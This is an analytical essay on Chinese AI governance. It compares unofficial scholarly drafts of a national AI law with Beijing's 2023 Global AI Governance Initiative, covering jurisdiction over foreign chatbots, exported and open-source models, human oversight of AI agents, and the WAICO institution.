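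Some of the drafts also turn China's international positions into local duties. The 2023 Initiative asked governments to manage AI in tiers of risk. Shenzhen and Shanghai require high-risk uses to be assessed in advance, and lower-risk uses to be disclosed in advance and checked later. The new drafts keep that model. Jiangsu, a large province north of Shanghai, would go further on transparency. In fields such as health care, finance and the courts, AI providers would have to give people who ask an understandable explanation of any algorithmic decision that may affect their rights. If such rules work, Chinese diplomats could cite them abroad without waiting for the national law.

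Scattered rules are hard for outsiders to read and copy, which is the weakness of this approach. An official in Tanzania who wants to know what China requires of a medical chatbot would have to look at the Cybersecurity Law, the Personal Information Protection Law, the generative AI measures and perhaps a provincial regulation, and work out which prevails. Few ministries have the staff or the Chinese-language skills to do this.

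China could solve part of this problem by publishing a translated guide to its existing rules, but a guide could not fill the gaps in them. The experts and local lawmakers whom 瞭望 interviewed support local experiments but think that liability, citizens' rights, governance across regions and international rule-making still need national law. This is a serious objection to the sector-first argument, though it does not settle whether China needs one general statute or several narrower ones. Zhi, who also wants clearer liability and some ministry rules raised to a higher legal level, disagrees with these critics mostly about timing.

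### How far the influence goes

Even if these channels work without a national law, they may not have given China much discourse power. In May 2026 Basu found that developing countries had not explicitly endorsed Beijing's AI diplomacy or backed the new institutions it proposed. They were selective about which Chinese AI products they bought and which seminars they attended. Many also saw value in human rights safeguards and wanted to keep working with the EU and the United States.

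Part of that finding was out of date eight weeks later, when Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and ten African countries signed the founding agreement of WAICO, a Chinese institution. Signing is a much stronger show of support than attending a seminar, so it is no longer accurate to say that developing countries have stayed away from China's new AI institutions.

Basu's broader point, that these countries are choosing what suits them rather than aligning with China, has held up better. Support has shrunk as governments have been asked to commit to more. More than 140 countries sponsored the non-binding 2024 UN resolution, but only 38 had become founding members of WAICO by November 2026. Membership may grow, since the organisation is new and Beijing is still inviting others. Joining WAICO also does not rule out commitments elsewhere. Georgia, for example, had already signed the Council of Europe's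 AI convention when it signed the WAICO agreement.

At first, few governments copied China's system for blocking foreign websites. Many now block content or shut down networks, including democracies such as India and Indonesia, but Basu attributes this mainly to their own domestic politics. Similar rules in two countries are therefore weak evidence that one influenced the other, and the same would be true if other countries passed AI laws resembling a future Chinese one.

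Some of China's recent gains also result more from Washington's actions than from Beijing's. The Trump administration cut the State Department's budget and staff for cyber diplomacy. At the start of 2026 it left the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights on the internet, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build cybersecurity skills. Basu argues that Chinese companies, academics and state-organised groups are filling the gap. This supports the view that a national AI law is not the main source of China's influence, although a later American government could reverse some of the gains by rejoining these bodies.

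WAICO's work may eventually make China's lack of a national AI law more important. Basu expects Beijing to use the organisation to build agreement among its members and then coordinate their positions at the UN. Harmonising standards would require members to compare their national rules, which signing the founding agreement did not. Members would then have reason to ask which Chinese rules apply to a given system and which authority enforces them, and China would find it harder to leave the gap on liability open.

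## Where a national law would fit Beijing's international positions and where it would conflict with them

Foreign governments that ask which Chinese rules apply to an AI system will want to read the national law itself. Until an official draft appears, the closest substitutes are several unofficial drafts by Chinese legal scholars. These drafts show how leading academic lawyers think about AI law, but they are not evidence of what the official text will say, because the legislature is free to ignore them.

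### Three unofficial drafts

A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state institution, published its Model Law in August 2023. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, published an English version, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). The group had issued version 2.0 by 2024, when a university journal discussed it in the symposium *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024). Article numbers below refer to version 1.0.

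In March 2024, seven experts led by Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law released a longer text, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), usually called the Scholars' Draft. Zhang later praised a different method in *Progressive AI regulation* (Zhang, 2026), writing that China's approach stands out for quick rules on specific problems rather than one overarching law.

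The newest draft comes from Zhejiang University, whose law school launched it with three legal research institutes on 24 September 2026. The team cut it from 174 articles to 99, visited more than 20 companies and exchanged views with ministries, according to Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026). Scholars told Caixin that the draft addresses companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many prior approvals and heavy burdens on small businesses. Version 2.0 followed on 7 November. Press reports on the Zhejiang draft focus on risk, AI agents and liability, so the table compares only the two older drafts with the 2023 Initiative.

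| Subject | The 2023 Initiative | Model Law 1.0 | Scholars' Draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| International cooperation | Broad consensus on norms; talks at the UN on a new institution; aid to developing countries | Joint rule-making and mutual recognition of rules and standards (Art. 11) | Joint rule-making (Art. 78); foreign aid (Art. 80) |
| Open source | Encourages open-sourcing of AI technology | Support for platforms and communities (Art. 16) | Support (Art. 19); relief from some liability (Art. 90); exemption for free open-source AI (Art. 95) |
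| Human oversight | AI always under human control | General principle (Art. 4); power to take over listed systems (Art. 50) | Supervision and audit (Art. 9); user oversight of "critical AI" (Art. 55) |
| Risk grading | Testing by risk level; tiered management | Permits for a "negative list", filing for the rest (Arts. 23–25) | Special regime for "critical AI" (Arts. 50, 61–62) |
| Military AI | Prudence, especially by major powers | Military departments to cooperate with the civilian AI office (Art. 12) | Separate rules from the Central Military Commission (Art. 95) |
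| Foreign restrictions | Opposes unilateral coercive measures | Blacklisting and reciprocal measures (Arts. 59–60) | Countermeasures (Art. 79) |

### Where the drafts match the diplomacy

The drafts match Beijing's positions most closely on international cooperation, where agreement requires the least commitment. Article 78 of Zhang and colleagues' draft takes whole phrases from the 2023 Initiative, and Article 80 repeats the Initiative's aim of closing the "intelligence divide" with developing countries. The Model Law's Chinese wording on governance frameworks with broad consensus (具有广泛共识) is almost the same as the Initiative's, but the Model Law came out two months earlier, so the scholars and diplomats were probably both using stock official language. An article of this kind would write capacity-building into statute without obliging any ministry to fund it.

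Mutual recognition is more practical. Besides Article 11 of the Model Law, Article 64 of the Scholars' Draft commits the state to promoting mutual recognition of safety assessment results, though it does not mention foreign results. Both articles fit the 2025 Action Plan, but neither draft settles practical questions such as who may accept a foreign test result. A law with similar provisions would leave Chinese negotiators roughly where they are now.

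The drafters had to turn the principle of human control into legal duties. The Model Law requires providers of listed systems to ensure that people can intervene or take over at any time. Zhang and colleagues' draft requires human supervision mechanisms in general terms, but also gives people significantly affected by an automated decision the right to have it made again with human involvement (Article 35).

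The Zhejiang team is more specific about AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks for a user. According to *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版* (杨, 2026), some actions, such as transferring money or deleting important data, could cause serious or nearly irreversible harm. For these, the team would require either human confirmation suited to the risk or limits the user has set in advance on the recipient, amount and period. The user could also stop a task midway, and the companies involved would have to halt the steps they control. A foreign legislature could adopt these rules almost unchanged.

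All three proposals grade risk, as the 2023 Initiative asks, but in different ways. The Model Law would have the national AI authority keep a list of sensitive products that need a permit. In the Scholars' Draft, "critical AI" includes systems in critical infrastructure, systems with a major effect on people's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain size. Developers and providers would assess these systems at least once a year.

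The Zhejiang team rates what a system can do on four levels, how reliable its judgement is on four, and how much its task matters on three. Sun Xiaoxia, who heads one of the institutes behind the draft, told Red Star News that danger comes from a mismatch among these ratings, not from a machine's power alone. A system that reads ordinary medical scans well may still be unfit to handle difficult cases by itself. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal 二十一世紀, makes a similar case against building a law around a list of risks. Sun concedes that the team must still work out how to test reliability and how large a gap counts as a mismatch. Until these questions are settled, foreign regulators would struggle to compare Chinese ratings with their own.

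Article 25 of the Model Law limits permits to legal entities established in China whose main person in charge is a Chinese citizen. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 Initiative, in which the Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls for equal rights, equal opportunities and equal rules among countries in developing and governing AI. Chinese officials could answer that the Initiative concerns states, not companies' access to the Chinese market, but a foreign developer that had to replace its local manager to get a permit would be unlikely to accept this.

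The countermeasure clauses are easier to defend. Beijing opposes unilateral measures that block other countries' AI development, and Article 79 of the Scholars' Draft allows China to respond only after another country has discriminated against Chinese citizens or organisations. Article 59 of the Model Law goes further by letting the AI authority act against a foreign company or individual even if their government has done nothing to China.

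Military AI would stay outside the general law. Zhang and colleagues leave it to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The EU's AI Act also excludes military systems, so this would be normal practice. But Chinese diplomats could not then cite the law as proof of the military restraint they ask of major powers.

### A chatbot in Nairobi

The sharpest tension concerns activity abroad. Article 2 of the Scholars' Draft applies the law to AI development, provision and use outside China that "may affect" China's national security, its public interests, or the rights and interests of people and organisations there. Article 2 of the Model Law is nearly identical. The translator of Zhang and colleagues notes that "outside" (境外) means beyond the mainland, so it includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan as well as foreign countries.

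Suppose a company in Nairobi with no users, staff or property in China trains a chatbot for Kenyan students. The chatbot tells them that Taiwan is an independent country, and Beijing considers the answer harmful to China's national security.

The host-country rule in the 2023 Initiative gives China no authority over the Nairobi company, which supplies only Kenya. Beijing could point to the next sentence, in which the ministry opposes using advantages in AI to spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' internal affairs, but it would have to argue that a homework tool does this. Even if that argument succeeded, China would not gain jurisdiction, because the sentence states an objection and gives no country legal authority.

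The Scholars' Draft would apply Chinese law to a foreign company if its AI system's answer "may affect" China's national security. Article 47 would require the company to prevent false and harmful content, and anything else that Chinese law prohibits. For a serious violation, Article 82 allows a fine of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover. China could not easily collect the fine from a company with no presence in China, but enforcement would become a real risk if the company later sought Chinese customers or opened an office in Shanghai.

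Article 41 of the Model Law would require the company to set up an office or appoint a representative in China, and Article 59 would let the AI authority restrict or ban its activities there, although the company has none. If educational chatbots were on the negative list, the company would also need a permit, which only an entity established in China can obtain, so it could not comply. This odd result is presumably unintended. Several of the Model Law's clauses seem to be adapted from China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which has close equivalents on representatives, blacklists and reciprocal measures.

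On a strict reading, the drafts are compatible with the 2023 Initiative, because the ministry never wrote that host-country law is the only law that may apply. But the drafts conflict with the idea of sovereignty behind the Initiative. If Kenya passed the same Article 2, a model built and used only in Hangzhou would fall under Kenyan law whenever it might affect Kenyan interests. Beijing would be unlikely to accept that, since it has long condemned American "long-arm jurisdiction", and in 2021 its commerce ministry issued rules to counter foreign laws that it thinks reach too far.

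Defenders of Article 2 can reply that many countries similarly apply some of their laws to conduct abroad. International law has long allowed a state to act against some foreign conduct that threatens its security, such as counterfeiting its currency, and competition authorities pursue foreign cartels that raise prices at home. The EU's AI Act covers companies outside the EU if they place a system on the EU market or if its output is used there. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法*, list incomplete jurisdiction among the five main faults of China's current AI legislation. They want the legislation's scope to reflect a global outlook, with fair and inclusive rules, and expect this to increase China's discourse power.

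This defence justifies applying the law abroad in some cases, but not wording as broad as "may affect". The EU's test would not cover the Nairobi chatbot, since nobody in the EU uses it. China's Data Security Law also sets a higher threshold, imposing liability for foreign data processing only if it harms Chinese interests. The official drafters could remove most of the conflict by requiring actual harm, or by covering only foreign services offered to people in China.

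### Exported and open models

Exports raise the opposite problem, because China's existing rules may cover too little. The 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. A Chinese company that sells a chatbot only in Indonesia therefore has no duty under the measures to test it or label its output.

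Under Beijing's diplomatic position, the company must obey Indonesian law. That works if Indonesia has suitable rules and enough staff to enforce them. Many of the developing countries whose support Beijing seeks lack one or both, so the duty to obey local law may require very little there.

Both older drafts would narrow this gap, because they cover AI development inside China wherever the customers are. Article 42 of the Scholars' Draft would require a developer in Hangzhou to assess security risks before supplying its product, with no exception for exports. It is less clear whether a company that serves Indonesian users from computers in China is "providing" AI within China. The official drafters would need to settle that point, because it determines whether providers' duties, including those on content, apply to such a company.

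The same breadth could cause problems if the law applied content rules abroad along with safety rules. Article 14 of the Model Law requires AI to adhere to "socialist core values" and bans output that "damages the national image". If applied to exports, it could make a Chinese chatbot in Jakarta refuse questions that Indonesian law allows it to answer, which would be hard to reconcile with respect for the host country's sovereignty. A better law would apply safety testing to every model developed in China but limit Chinese content rules to services for users in China, a distinction that neither draft makes.

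Open models are a larger gap. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the model. Article 95 of the Scholars' Draft excludes "free and open-source AI" from the whole law. Large foundation models count as critical AI under Article 50, but their developers could apparently avoid every duty in the law by releasing them as free and open source. The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with Article 90, which protects providers of open-source foundation models from sharing liability for some misuse by others. They wouldn't need that protection if the law never applied to them, unless Article 90 is meant for open models that are not free.

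The Model Law has no such exclusion. Its definition of a provider includes anyone who offers AI to the public, whether or not for commercial purposes, so it would probably cover a company that released a model for free.

The choice between these approaches matters for Beijing's safety commitments because so much foreign use of Chinese AI involves downloaded models. The 2023 Initiative calls for AI that people can audit, supervise and trace. It also encourages open-sourcing, which lets a university in Zambia run an advanced model without paying for it or depending on a foreign company's servers. But once developers release a model this way, they cannot recall it or see how people use it. A full exemption would support open-sourcing but leave auditing, supervision and tracing to developers' goodwill.

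There are options in between. The EU also exempts free and open-source AI from many duties, but the exemption doesn't cover systems in banned or high-risk uses, and developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must still assess and reduce the models' risks. In August 2026 Hangzhou published a draft local regulation with a separate chapter on open source, a national first according to *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节* in the Hangzhou newspaper 每日商报 (2026). The city proposes graded safety assessments for open-source AI. A national law could exempt small projects and require tests of the most capable models before release, when developers can still fix or withhold them.

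### The charge that China exports state control

Critics such as Basu and commentators at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a security think tank, argue that China wants international norms to mirror its controls at home.

In the 2023 Initiative, the ministry objects to AI being used to interfere in other countries' "social systems" and "social order" (社会制度及社会秩序). Most governments oppose foreign disinformation campaigns, but interference in "social order" could also include criticism of a ruling party. If a phrase like that entered an international agreement, a government could cite it to justify blocking a foreign chatbot that discussed corruption. Article 14 of the Model Law shows what a domestic version of this wording might look like.

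The Scholars' Draft is less open to criticism on speech because it includes no list of political content and refers to what other laws prohibit. Its provisions on state power are mixed. Article 69 lets government bodies use AI decisions only as a reference for administrative action. But under Article 84, when a state body breaks the law, its superior or an AI regulator orders a correction, and the penalties apply to individual officials. Article 76 permits AI-based social credit scoring if it does not infringe people's equal access to public services or their other rights, whereas the EU bans social scoring.

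Beijing replies that it does not ask anyone to adopt its system. The ministry wrote in the 2023 Initiative that international consensus should rest on full respect for differences in national policies and practices (充分尊重各国政策和实践差异性). The Initiative's points on equal rights and host-country law are consistent with that position. On this view, Brazil may protect political speech by chatbots, China may restrict it, and neither should force its choice on the other.

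That is a fair answer to the claim that China wants every country to copy its censorship, but not to the narrower criticism that a norm of non-interference protects governments that already censor and makes it harder for others to object. People in those countries would gain little from their government's freedom to choose its own rules.

The reply also depends on Chinese law not interfering with other countries' choices. Article 2 of either draft would weaken the reply, because China would be claiming authority over a Kenyan company's answers to Kenyan students. Beijing would lose little by narrowing the clause, since it could rarely enforce the clause against companies with no business in China, and its promise to respect other countries' rules would be easier to believe.
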